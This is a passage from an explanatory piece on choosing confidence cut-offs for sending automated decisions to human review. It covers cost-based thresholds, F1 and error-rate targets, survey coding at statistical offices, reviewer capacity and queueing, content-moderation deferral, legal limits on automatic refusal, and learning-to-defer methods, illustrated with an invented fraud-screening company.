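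The right cut-off depends on the cost of an error, so it differs from field to field. If checking a field costs $1, 1% of checked fields stay wrong, and a wrong payment total costs $500, a person should check totals with a confidence below 0.988. If a wrong phone number costs $4, the cut-off for phone numbers is 0.74. A uniform cut-off of 0.90 would be wrong for both. It would accept a total with a confidence of 0.95, at an average cost of $25, when checking it would cost $6, including the errors that remain. It would also send a phone number with a confidence of 0.80 to a person, spending $1.04 to avoid an average loss of $0.80. For a field where an error costs only $1, review costs more than it saves at any confidence level.

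The stakes depend on how a field is used as well as on its type. Lonkar gives the example of a date, which matters moderately in a search index but can be legally critical when it sets a filing deadline. The same software would need a different cut-off for each use, even if it read the date with the same confidence. Lonkar's argument is purely theoretical and includes no data on actual losses, so an organisation would have to estimate its own.

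### How the goal moves the review band

Some teams avoid prices and tune their cut-offs to a performance measure instead. Every such measure contains an implicit judgement about which errors matter.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, counts all errors equally, so the best single cut-off for it is 0.5. Muric and Minton show that reviewing a case scored *p* prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors on average, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. A team therefore gets the most correct decisions from a given number of reviews by reviewing the cases closest to 0.5, however the scores are distributed.

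F1 combines precision and recall, and teams often use it when one class is rare. Its formula is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of bad cases stopped, *FP* the number of false blocks and *FN* the number of false approvals. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated scores the best cut-off is exactly half of the highest F1 that the classifier can reach. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the cut-off is never above 0.5.

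The denominator of F1 is the number of bad cases plus the number of blocked cases. Blocking one more case with score *p* adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so blocking more cases no longer helps once *p* falls to half of F1.

The company reaches its highest F1, 0.649, by blocking bands D, E and F. Half of that is 0.325, very close to the cut-off of one third that its costs require. This is a coincidence, because the cost cut-off depends only on *a* and *b*, whereas the F1 cut-off depends on all the other cases in the batch.

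Suppose another filter removed bands D, E and F before they reached the classifier. The highest possible F1 would fall to 0.175 and the cut-off to 0.087, so the software would block band C even though the cases in it had not changed. It would turn away 540 honest customers a day to stop 60 frauds, at a cost of $270,000, whereas approving the whole band would cost $60,000.

Lipton and colleagues found that when a classifier has no useful information and gives every case the same score, labelling every case positive maximises F1. The company would then block all 10,000 cases and lose $4.8 million a day, compared with $321,000 if it approved them all. They met the same problem when assigning 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles. If a classifier lacks the features that predict a rare heading, tuning each heading's cut-off for F1 makes it assign that heading to a large number of articles.

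The choice of measure also changes which cases are most worth reviewing. Muric and Minton note that using F1 moves the most useful reviews below 0.5 and can make the review band lopsided. The table shows the gain from 100 reviews in each of the company's three uncertain bands, measured from the best single cut-off for each goal.

| Band | Score | Errors avoided | Rise in F1 | Error costs avoided |
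|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.018 | $10,000 |
| D | 0.40 | 40 | 0.059 | $30,000 |
| E | 0.85 | 15 | 0.014 | $7,500 |

Band D is the first choice for review on every measure. Band E comes second when the bands are ranked by accuracy, because more of its automatic decisions are wrong than band C's. Band C comes second when they are ranked by F1 or by the company's costs, because its errors are missed frauds. A team that tuned its review band for accuracy would spend analysts' time on honest customers who look suspicious, while letting through losses that are cheaper to find.

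### Target error rates in statistical offices

The most common alternative to a cost calculation is to automate as many cases as a target error rate allows. Statistical offices have used this approach to code survey answers about people's occupations and industries.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested a simple word-frequency model on half a million census records that experts had coded. It aimed for 95% accuracy among the automatically coded records and chose a cut-off of 0.6 from a graph of accuracy against confidence. For occupations, the model coded 73% of records with 95% accuracy, while the existing matching tool coded 62% with 86% accuracy. The same cut-off missed the target for industries, where the model coded 76% of records with 92% accuracy.

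ONS also tried setting a separate cut-off for each code. On the census and the Labour Force Survey, this was seldom better than a single cut-off. A cut-off that meets its target on one set of records may also miss it on another. On three surveys that had supplied no training data, separate cut-offs set for 95% accuracy reached 90%, 86% and 81%. The lowest figure came from a survey of recent graduates, whose jobs may differ most from those in the training records.

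The US Census Bureau receives more than 2 million descriptions of jobs and industries a year from the American Community Survey. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model coder that the bureau introduced in late 2025. A cut-off of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, the highest rate the bureau allows its human coders. If either the industry or the occupation code falls below the cut-off, both go to a person. The software codes 52% of responses completely, up from 28% under the old system, which spares the human coders about 500,000 cases a year.

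AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning in official statistics, also took human coders as its standard. Part of its system compares an answer with known job titles and other descriptions, and automatically accepts a match with a similarity of at least 0.91. This keeps the error rate below 3–4%, in line with manual coding. This matching and a neural network together code from 13% of answers (for industries) to 38% (for occupations).

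| Source | Cut-off | What the score measures | Error rate among automatic codes | Share coded automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, census occupations | 0.6 | Model's probability | 5% | 73% |
| Beckhusen and colleagues | 0.82 | Model's probability | About 6% | 52% (both codes) |
| AIML4OS | 0.91 | Similarity of text | Below 3–4% | 13–38% (with neural network) |

The cut-offs cannot be compared with each other. The European one is not a probability, and a cut-off of 0.6 gave ONS a slightly lower error rate than 0.82 gave the Census Bureau because the models, the questions and the mix of easy and hard answers differ.

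Matching the error rate of human coders is a reasonable aim for an office that wants its data to be no worse than before, and it is easier to defend than an invented price for a wrong code. But the software codes the clearest answers itself, and people probably make fewer mistakes on those than average. An automatic error rate of 6% could therefore be higher than the human rate on the same answers.

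### What a target error rate leaves undecided

Franc and colleagues explain that organisations avoid cost calculations because the cost of a review and the cost of an error can be hard to compare when they have different units. For example, a coder's wage gives the cost of an hour of review, but a wrong occupation code has no market price.

They also prove that the best rule has the same form whether an organisation wants to minimise total cost, automate as many cases as possible within a target error rate, or minimise the error rate at a required coverage. The rule automates the cases with the lowest expected loss and sends the rest to human review. Only the cut-off differs. It can be calculated in advance from the costs, but under a target it depends on the whole mix of cases.

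A target limits the average error rate, so very safe cases can offset very risky ones. Suppose the company lets people decide every case the software does not approve, and requires that at most 1% of automatic approvals be bad. Approving bands A to C gives a rate of 0.91%, so to automate as much as possible, the company would also approve 23 of the 250 band D cases, picked at random. Each of those 23 has a 40% chance of being fraudulent, and approving it costs $400 on average, compared with $20 for a review. Franc and colleagues prove that this rule, including the random choice among cases with equal risk, is optimal for the target.

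If the company then gained another 7,000 very safe cases like those in band A, the same target would let it approve 184 of the band D cases instead of 23, even though the band D cases would be just as risky as before. A cut-off based on costs would stay at 0.02, because the cost of approving a band D case would not have changed.

The 1% target permits policies with very different costs. With a lower cut-off of 0.02, only 0.3% of automatic approvals are bad, and the policy costs $47,000 a day if people decide all the other cases. The policy that automates as much as the target allows costs about $104,000 a day. Comparing the costs of errors and review determines how far below the 1% limit it is worth going, because the cheapest policy sends cases to review until the next review would cost more than the error it prevents.

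Setting a target also doesn't settle which errors to count. In a single overall error rate, a false approval counts the same as a false block, and a wrong payment total counts the same as a misspelt street. Lonkar proves that one system can score better than another on a weighted average while doing worse on a critical field, and so proposes separate limits for critical items such as amounts, account numbers and minus signs. Each limit needs its own evidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate for a field is below 0.1%, an organisation must check 2,995 independent examples of that field and find no errors. Invoices from one supplier share a template, so they are not independent, and more examples would be needed.

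In *Decision Criteria For Using Automated Coding In Survey Processing*, a paper from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Gillman uses a cost model to connect several criteria, including the acceptable error rate, the share of cases the software must code, and the upkeep of the system.

An office that prefers to set a target can still work out the cost it implies for a wrong code. At ONS's cut-off of 0.6, the least certain code accepted has a 40% chance of being wrong, if the scores are calibrated. Accepting it makes sense only if a wrong code costs no more than 2.5 times as much as coding the answer by hand. The Census Bureau's cut-off of 0.82 implies a ratio of 5.6, or 8.3 if human coders get 6% of those answers wrong. People who can't agree on the dollar cost of a wrong code, or who dispute the company's $1,000, may find it easier to say whether a ratio like 2.5 is too low.

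## Setting cut-offs from what analysts can handle

Cut-offs based on costs alone would send the invented company's analysts 950 cases a day, and they can read 400. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) models a more severe shortage of analyst time. The study, written at the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, describes a hypothetical analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to view 100. Choosing at random, the analyst would find an average of one useful image every ten days.

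Two systems could help by flagging the images that look useful.

| | Useful images flagged | Useless images left unflagged | Accuracy | Total flagged | Useful images found in 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% | about 206 | 3 |
| System 2 | 10% | 99% | 99% | about 101 | 1 |

If an analyst can view only 100 images, the less accurate system finds about three times as many useful ones. System 1 flags about 206 images, six of them useful, so the analyst finds about three. System 2 flags about 101, and only one is useful. It scores higher on accuracy because it raises 100 fewer false alarms and misses only five more useful images.

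The analyst could also use either system to save time. They would find one useful image every ten days, the same as without help, by viewing 3.3 images a day with System 1 or 10 with System 2.

Ish and colleagues' model calculates how many useful images an analyst finds for a given number of views. Managers then decide whether that is enough. The model doesn't assign a value to a missed image because, they argue, nobody can defensibly quantify the harm of missing a piece of intelligence, although the analyst time a false alarm takes is easy to count. This approach suits organisations that know their staffing better than they know how much harm their errors cause.

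### How many cases to flag

Ish and colleagues show that an adjustable cut-off should usually be set so that the system flags exactly as many images as the analyst can review. If it flags more, the analyst picks among them at random and spends part of the day on weaker candidates. If it flags fewer, the analyst runs out and fills the remaining time with unflagged images, also chosen at random. System 1 flags twice as many images as the analyst can view, so with a stricter cut-off the analyst would probably find more than three useful images.

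The proof requires that, as the cut-off is lowered, each new batch of flagged images contains a smaller share of useful ones than the batch before. Calibrated scores meet this condition, apart from ties. With a demonstration classifier, an analyst who had time to review 40% of the items found between 40% and nearly 100% of the useful ones, depending on the cut-off.

A change in staffing therefore calls for a new cut-off, and can even change which classifier is better. If one classifier has higher precision and another has higher recall, the first is better for a small team and the second for a large one.

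In the model, the analyst sees only a yes-or-no flag. An analyst who could see the scores could start with the highest and stop when the day ends, so there would be no cut-off to tune. The model also assumes that all useful images are equally useful and that the unread ones need no further decision. The company's software, however, must approve or block every payment that no one reads.

### Ranking cases by the loss a review avoids

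If analysts make no mistakes, reviewing a case avoids the expected loss from the best automatic decision. For a case with score *p*, that loss is the smaller of *pa* and (1 − *p*)*b*, where *a* is the $1,000 cost of a false approval and *b* is the $500 cost of a false block. The company should rank its cases by this amount and send the top 400 to review.

| Band | Cases | Best automatic decision | Loss avoided per review | Reviews when ranked by loss avoided | Reviews when ranked by score |
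|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 250 | Block | $300 | 250 | 250 |
| C | 600 | Approve | $100 | 150 | 0 |
| E | 100 | Block | $75 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 2,000 | Approve | $10 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 50 | Block | $10 | 0 | 50 |
| A | 7,000 | Approve | $1 | 0 | 0 |

The analysts review all of band D and 150 cases from band C. The remaining errors cost $80,000 a day: $72,000 for 72 false approvals and $8,000 for 16 false blocks. If the analysts reviewed the highest scores first, errors would cost $87,000 a day. Neither total includes the $8,000 daily cost of the reviews, which is the same either way.

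Moving 150 reviews a day from bands E and F to band C stops 15 more frauds, worth $15,000, and wrongly blocks 16 good customers, at a cost of $8,000. This saves $7,000 a day compared with ranking by score. Analysts find more bad cases when reviews are ranked by score, 234 a day instead of 115, but the software would have blocked 134 of those 234 without their help. A manager who judged the analysts by the number of frauds they found would therefore choose the more expensive rule.

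One more review would go to another band C case and avoid $100 of loss, five times what the review costs. The company can use this $100 to calculate its cut-offs. In the earlier formulas, the lower cut-off was *c*/*a* and the upper one 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* was the $20 price of a review. When capacity is short, each review also takes a slot that could have gone to another case, so the company should set *c* to $100 instead. The lower cut-off then rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and the upper one falls from 0.96 to 0.80. Band C lies exactly on the lower cut-off, so only 150 of its 600 cases get a review, even though all have the same score.

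Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. An assignment rule can subtract the shadow price of each worker's capacity from that worker's expected accuracy on a case, then give the case to the worker, human or model, with the highest result. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that a rule of this form is optimal for any number of people and models, each with a fixed share of the work. Where several cases tie at the boundary, some random choice is needed to meet the shares exactly.

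When one person and one model share the work, the person should get the cases where their advantage over the model is largest. These aren't always the cases where the model is least certain, because the person may do no better on some of them. Wu and colleagues give an example with two language models, which answer 47% and 32% of exam questions correctly overall. The weaker model does better on college chemistry, so it should get those questions.

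### When the law restricts automatic refusal

The $80,000 plan blocks 150 payments a day without human review, which some laws restrict. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

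The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A single declined payment may not be serious enough to count, but closing someone's account probably would be. An organisation can't always avoid the rule by having an employee confirm the software's output. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

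Other laws apply to refusals in particular fields. A California law in force since 2025 requires a physician or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health plan denies care as medically unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts automatically, but they may not use software alone to decide a user's complaint about a removal. The GDPR may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 EU governments agreed their position on amending it, ahead of negotiations with the other EU institutions.

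If the company may not block anyone automatically, every case that isn't reviewed is approved. A review then avoids more loss the higher the score, so the best rule is to review the highest scores first. As in the earlier example of approve-only automation, bands D, E and F exactly fill the 400 review places. Errors cost $87,000 a day, $7,000 more than with automatic blocking, but the company blocks no good customers.

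The ban on automatic blocking becomes far more expensive when analysts are overloaded. If band D doubled to 500 cases in a bad week, a company allowed to block automatically would review 400 of them and block the other 100, and its errors would cost $125,000 a day. Under the ban, analysts would review bands F and E and half of band D, and the software would have to approve the other 250 cases, 40% of which are fraudulent. Errors would then cost $187,000 a day. A company under the ban has more reason to keep spare analysts, because it can't resort to blocking when the queue gets too long.

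### Why each extra review is worth less

With automatic blocking allowed, the company's first 250 reviews each avoid $300 of loss, the next 600 avoid $100 and the next 100 avoid $75. After that, a review avoids at most $10, which is less than it costs. Yu and colleagues prove that returns diminish like this whenever an organisation ranks its cases by expected saving, because the saving from reviewing one case doesn't depend on which other cases it reviews. The best use of *k* reviews is therefore on the *k* cases with the largest expected savings, and each further review can't save more than the one before it.

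The proof also shows that extra capacity only adds cases to the list. If the company raised its capacity from 400 to 500, the analysts would still review the original 400. Managers can therefore hire gradually and work out in advance what each new analyst would save. The company is understaffed, since capacity for another 450 reviews would cost $9,000 and prevent $45,000 of losses a day.

This reasoning assumes that each saving is independent of the others, which isn't always true in fraud work. A review that exposes one stolen card may lead the analyst to a dozen linked payments, and the first review is then worth more than its own score indicates.

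### Risk and review value

Ranking by expected saving requires an estimate of what the reviewer can achieve as well as of the chance of an error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, separate the two for answers that language models write about documents. They rank each answer by

$$\text{review value}=\frac{r\,c\,h}{q},$$

where *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how easily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is how serious the error would be and *q* is the cost of the review. (Here *c* is not the price of a review, as it was above.) If an answer gives the wrong figure from a table, a reviewer can look up the right one. If it exaggerates how widely a finding applies, the reviewer may have to work out what the evidence supports.

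The researchers tested the formula on 720 answers built from public datasets on finance and science. Half of the answers contained deliberate errors, and 144 of the 720 could be reviewed. Whether answers were ranked by risk or by value, nearly all of those reviewed were wrong, so neither ranking could have caught many more. But only about 43 of the wrong answers chosen by risk could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 102 of those chosen by value. Ranking by risk left 88% of all wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 72% for ranking by value.

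The value ranking had a serious drawback. In one run that the researchers examined closely, it sent nearly all the wrong numbers to review but none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. Across the tests, the errors it left unreviewed were more severe in total than those the risk ranking left. The researchers also chose the ratings for how correctable each type of error was, and their rules for counting an answer as corrected depend on the same error types, so part of the value ranking's gain is built into the test. When they shifted the ratings at random by up to 0.3, the value ranking still did better in 84% of trials.

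The distinction matters less for payments, where an analyst who recognises a fraud can stop it, than for work such as coding survey answers, where some answers are too vague for anyone to code correctly.

When reviews take different amounts of time, dividing by *q* ranks cases by saving per minute. This is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't always give the largest total saving. Suppose an analyst has an hour left, and one case takes 40 minutes and saves $400 while another takes 60 minutes and saves $540. The first saves more per minute, but the second saves more in the hour, unless a third case that saves more than $140 fits into the spare 20 minutes. Finding the best combination is called the knapsack problem. With hundreds of short cases, the rule of thumb saves nearly as much as the best combination.

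### What happens when cases have to wait

The calculations so far assume that analysts start the day with a complete list of cases. But in most review teams, cases arrive throughout the day and wait until someone is free. The table shows the result for one reviewer who averages six minutes per case and so can handle 10 an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number of cases waiting or under review | Average time from arrival to decision |
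|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 60 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 120 minutes |

These figures come from the standard model in which cases arrive at random and review times vary widely. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is 1/(10 − *λ*), where *λ* is the number of arrivals per hour. Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour adds 19% to the work and quadruples this time. At 10 arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit even though the reviewer can handle 10 an hour, because the reviewer cannot recover time lost when no case is waiting.

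Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a review begins:

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot m.$$

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *m* is the average review time and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The table assumes *v* = 1. If every review took exactly six minutes, *v* would be zero and the average wait at nine arrivals an hour would fall from 54 minutes to 27. Variation lengthens the queue because one long case delays every case behind it.

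A team can become faster on average and still have longer queues. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes one hour by hand and averages 0.85 hours with AI assistance. Most assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but a few contain errors that the check misses, and these tasks come back for long repairs. If fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, tasks wait longer with the assisted team. A review team may face a similar problem when a classifier takes over the easy cases, because the remaining cases could vary more in how long they take to review.

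Waiting times also complicate RAND's advice to flag exactly as many items as analysts can review, because RAND's model drops unread images at the end of the day. If analysts must eventually review every flagged case, a team that receives as many cases as it can handle will fall further and further behind. The company's earlier cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.90 send 350 cases a day to analysts who can read 400, which keeps them busy 87.5% of the time. The team needs the spare capacity of 50 reviews a day to make decisions quickly.

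A large team can run closer to its limit than one person can, because each case goes to whoever is free first. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a simulator that Facebook built for its moderation queues. A team in Texas had 1,660 hours of reviewer time for 1,601 hours of work, so it was busy 96.4% of the time, and the average job took 189 seconds from arrival to decision. Giving the team one more queue increased the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and kept the reviewers busy 99.6% of the time. The average job then took 1,343 seconds, or about 22 minutes.

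### Cut-offs that move with the queue

A long queue is a reason to send fewer cases to human review. Lykouris and Weng argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) that fixed cut-offs don't account for queue length. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

In the model, a harmful post does damage in every period it stays online, and a good post loses viewers in every period it is wrongly down. A review is useful only while people would still see the post. Suppose one post arrives each period, the classifier rates all posts equally risky, and a reviewer needs an average of two periods per post. A fixed cut-off must then send either all posts to review or none. Sending none leaves the reviewer with nothing to do, while sending all makes the queue grow until most posts would no longer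 have an audience by the time the reviewer reaches them.

Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review if

$$\beta\,r\,\ell\ge Q,$$

where *r* is the average loss per period from the best automatic decision, *ℓ* is the number of periods in which people view the post, *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting and *β* is a constant that sets how long a queue to tolerate. For example, suppose that *r* is 1 and *ℓ* is 100. Their recommended value of *β* for a single type of post is then 1/√100, or 0.1, so the software sends a post to review only if at most 10 are waiting. The queue never exceeds 11 posts, and a post waits around 20 periods, a fifth of its useful life.

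They prove that this rule is much better than fixed cut-offs for posts with long lives. In the worst case, the extra loss from a fixed cut-off, compared with an ideal system with the same number of reviewers, is proportional to a post's lifetime, while the extra loss from their rule grows only with the square root of that lifetime. The proof assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly and, in this version, that the software knows the average loss for each type of post.

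In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem for language models that can pass questions to an expert. The best rule sends a question to the expert if the expected penalty for a wrong answer is greater than the penalty for a review plus the penalty for delaying later questions. They prove that the delay penalty never decreases as the queue grows, so when the queue is longer, an answer must be less reliable to justify a review.

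In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round. Without the waiting penalty, the system should refer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being correct. With it, this cut-off is never above 69%, even when the queue is empty, and it falls as questions accumulate, until the system refers nothing once eight are waiting.

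Rules that accounted for the queue generally did much better than rules that ignored it, except when the expert could always finish one question before the next arrived. But a queue-based rule still needs a good estimate of how often the model is right. When one small model gave the same answer to a medical exam question in all 20 attempts, that answer was correct only 79% of the time. A rule that treated the rate of agreement as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best rule that learned the model's accuracy from expert answers.

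The company could use the same idea by adding the cost of delay to the $20 price of a review. The table puts the combined cost into the formulas for the two cut-offs.

| Cost of a review, including delay | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Bands that go to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.02 | 0.96 | C, D, E |
| $50 | 0.05 | 0.90 | C, D, E |
| $90 | 0.09 | 0.82 | C, D |
| $200 | 0.20 | 0.60 | D |
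| $320 | 0.32 | 0.36 | none |

As the queue grows, the range sent to human review narrows from both ends. Band E is the first to be removed from review, because blocking it automatically does the least harm, and band D is the last.

This keeps waiting times down, but it reduces scrutiny when fraud is most common. Bartolucci and Vivo find the same effect in a model of people checking AI drafts. When risky drafts became more frequent, the queue grew, and the best policy changed from checking drafts with at least an 11% chance of error to checking only those with at least 33%. A gang could flood the queue with suspicious payments to raise the lower cut-off, so that more of its other frauds are approved automatically. The company could cap the lower cut-off, and accept longer waits or call in more analysts once the cut-off reaches that limit.

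### Testing cut-offs in a simulator

The formulas for waiting times assume steady arrivals and staffing. Makhijani and colleagues say that neither was steady at Facebook, where reviewers had different languages and skills, and jobs could move between queues or reopen. Ordinary experiments were also difficult because the same reviewers work on several queues, so changing one queue affects the others.

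The QUEST simulator instead replays past jobs and reviewer schedules under different settings. To test a new cut-off, it calculates which jobs would have entered the queue, how long they would have waited, and how many violations reviewers would have caught. The records include how people eventually judged each job and how the post's views grew, so the simulator can count the harm done while a post waited.

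The simulator can also test the order in which reviewers take jobs. Facebook wanted quick decisions on jobs likely to need escalation without leaving others waiting past their deadlines. Each job's priority was its estimated probability of escalation plus a weighted term that grew with its waiting time. A larger weight meant fewer missed deadlines but slower decisions on the escalated jobs, and the simulator showed the size of this trade-off.

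The best order for reviewing queues can depend on how many reviewers are available. Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways of dividing reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C. They measured a job's value by the harm a review would prevent relative to the effort it took, and most of the valuable jobs were in A and C. When reviewers were scarce, working through A, then B, then C was better because they spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, reserving 60% of the work for A and C together was better, because the strict order used the extra time on B before anyone reached C. The researchers disguised some figures to protect company data, so the comparisons show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

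### Fixed cut-offs or a fixed number of reviews

Without a simulator or a queue-based rule, an organisation can keep its cut-offs fixed and let the workload vary, or keep the number of reviews fixed and let the cut-offs vary.

With fixed cut-offs, a case with a given score gets the same treatment every day, which is easy to explain to customers and regulators. But the analysts need spare capacity because the daily number of reviews varies, even if cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 350 reviews a day, demand would exceed 400 on fewer than one day in 200, but that would rise to almost half of all days with an average of 400. Fraud tends to come in bursts, so a real team would need a larger margin.

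In the bad week with 500 band D cases, cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.90 leave too little margin. The analysts receive 200 more cases a day than they can read, so after five days 1,000 payments are waiting, which is two and a half days' work. If customers tolerate the delay and the analysts eventually read everything, errors cost $87,500 a day. If the number of reviews is fixed instead, the analysts take the 400 most valuable cases each day and the software decides the rest immediately. No backlog builds up, but errors cost $125,000 a day. Fixed cut-offs are therefore cheaper in this week only if the delays cost the company less than $37,500 a day.

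On quiet days, a fixed number of reviews makes better use of the analysts than fixed cut-offs. If band D had only 125 cases, the fixed cut-offs would produce 225 reviews and leave capacity for 175 more. Using that capacity on band C would avoid $17,500 of loss at a cost of $3,500. But a payment scored 0.10 might be reviewed on Tuesday and approved automatically on Wednesday. These calculations assume that analysts work equally well at any pace, although they work less well when tired.

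A fixed daily number is harder to apply when each decision takes only seconds, because the company can't rank the day's payments before they have all arrived. It could set each day's cut-offs using the scores from recent days. Wu and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the cut-off after every case. If a company wants people to review 4% of its cases, the method adds 0.96 to a counter for each case sent to an analyst and subtracts 0.04 for each case decided automatically, but never lets the counter fall below zero. The higher the counter, the more a case must gain from review before it goes to an analyst. This keeps the share of cases reviewed close to 4% over time, and the company doesn't have to predict the day's arrivals.

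Whichever method it uses, the company does not have to fill all 400 places. On a day with only 300 payments in bands C, D and E, the analysts should stop at 300, because any further review would cost more than it saves.

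## What reviewers add and where they fail

So far, the example has assumed that the invented company's analysts make no mistakes. If they instead catch 80% of the fraudulent cases they review and wrongly stop 5% of the legitimate ones, a reviewed case with score *p* loses an average of 200*p* dollars from missed fraud and 25(1 − *p*) dollars from wrongful stops. The table compares this loss, excluding the $20 cost of the review, with the loss from the best automatic decision.

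| Band | Score | Best automatic decision | Loss without review | Loss after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | Approve | $1 | $25.18 |
| B | 0.01 | Approve | $10 | $26.75 |
| C | 0.10 | Approve | $100 | $42.50 |
| D | 0.40 | Block | $300 | $95 |
| E | 0.85 | Block | $75 | $173.75 |
| F | 0.98 | Block | $10 | $196.50 |

Review still helps in bands C and D, but in band E it more than doubles the loss. Analysts who read all 100 band E cases would approve about 14 of the 15 good customers the software would have blocked, saving about $7,000 a day. But they would also approve 17 frauds, at a cost of $17,000. The company should therefore block band E automatically, even if its analysts have time to spare.

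The software's confidence is a poor guide to where human review helps. The software is wrong for 15% of band E and 10% of band C, so a rule that sent the least certain cases to people would choose band E first. But the analysts are wrong about 17.75% of band E and 6.5% of band C, so they do worse than the software in band E and better in band C. Wu and colleagues' rule that review belongs where people do better than the model also applies here, and those cases may not be the ones where the model is unsure.

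The cut-offs change accordingly. Let *h* be the share of bad cases that analysts catch and *f* the share of good cases that they wrongly stop. With *a*, *b* and *c* again standing for the costs of a false approval, a false block and a review, a case is worth reviewing when

$$\frac{c+fb}{ha+fb}<p<\frac{(1-f)\,b-c}{(1-h)\,a+(1-f)\,b}.$$

For the company, the review band shrinks from 0.02–0.96 to about 0.055–0.674.

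With 400 reviews a day, the best plan is still to review all of band D and 150 cases from band C, but errors now cost $110,125 a day, up from $80,000 with perfect analysts. Reviewing the highest scores first now costs $27,825 a day more than the best plan, up from $7,000. A company that is not allowed to block anyone automatically has to review in that order, so it pays the extra $27,825.

### Learning where people do better

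In this example, an analyst's accuracy depends only on whether a case is bad. Real analysts are probably better at some kinds of fraud than others, in ways that the score doesn't capture. Learning-to-defer methods use past human decisions to estimate where people are more accurate than the model, and send those cases to people.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied the idea to photographs of the retina, which doctors check for eye disease caused by diabetes. They already had a neural network that graded the photographs, and they trained two more, one to predict when doctors would make a mistake and one to predict when the grading network would. Most of the training images had no established correct grade, so the network for human error learned to predict when doctors would disagree with each other. The researchers then ranked the images by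 predicted human error minus predicted model error, gave the highest-ranked images to the grading network, and left the rest to the doctors.

The test used a smaller set of images whose grades several doctors had agreed on after discussing each case. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the software alone about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, although the doctors were more accurate than the software on only about 5% of the images. Part of the gain came from collecting more opinions on each image that stayed with the doctors, since the total number of doctors' readings was kept the same.

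A simpler rule sent doctors the images with the grading network's least certain outputs. It also beat both the doctors and the software alone, but by less. The software made no errors on the 35% of images that this rule ranked as safest to automate. Ranking by the predicted difference raised that share to 44%. An ideal ranking based on the true error rates did much better than either rule, so most of the possible gain depends on predicting human error more accurately.

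Raghu and colleagues trained their grading network without regard to the doctors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the rule for deferring together. Each training example consists of a case, its true class and the decision that an expert made about it. The network has one output for each class and an extra output for "defer", and it turns these outputs into shares *q* that add up to 1. Training minimises the average of

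$$-\log q_{y}-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}},$$

where *y* is the true class, *m* is the expert's decision, and $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the expert was wrong, training raises only the share of the true class. If the expert was right, it raises the share of "defer" as well. The researchers prove that the ideal solution defers a case exactly when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the most probable class.

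A confidence cut-off uses only the model's side of that comparison, so it can't send the company's band C to people without sending band E too. The learned rule would defer band C but not band E. Two separate cut-offs on the score can do the same here, but they fail when the analysts' accuracy varies among cases with the same score, for example because the analysts can see something the model can't.

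Training both parts together also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that can draw only one straight line between two classes, with data from two groups that need different lines. Trained alone, the model fits neither group well. If an expert handles one group perfectly, joint training can fit the line to the other group.

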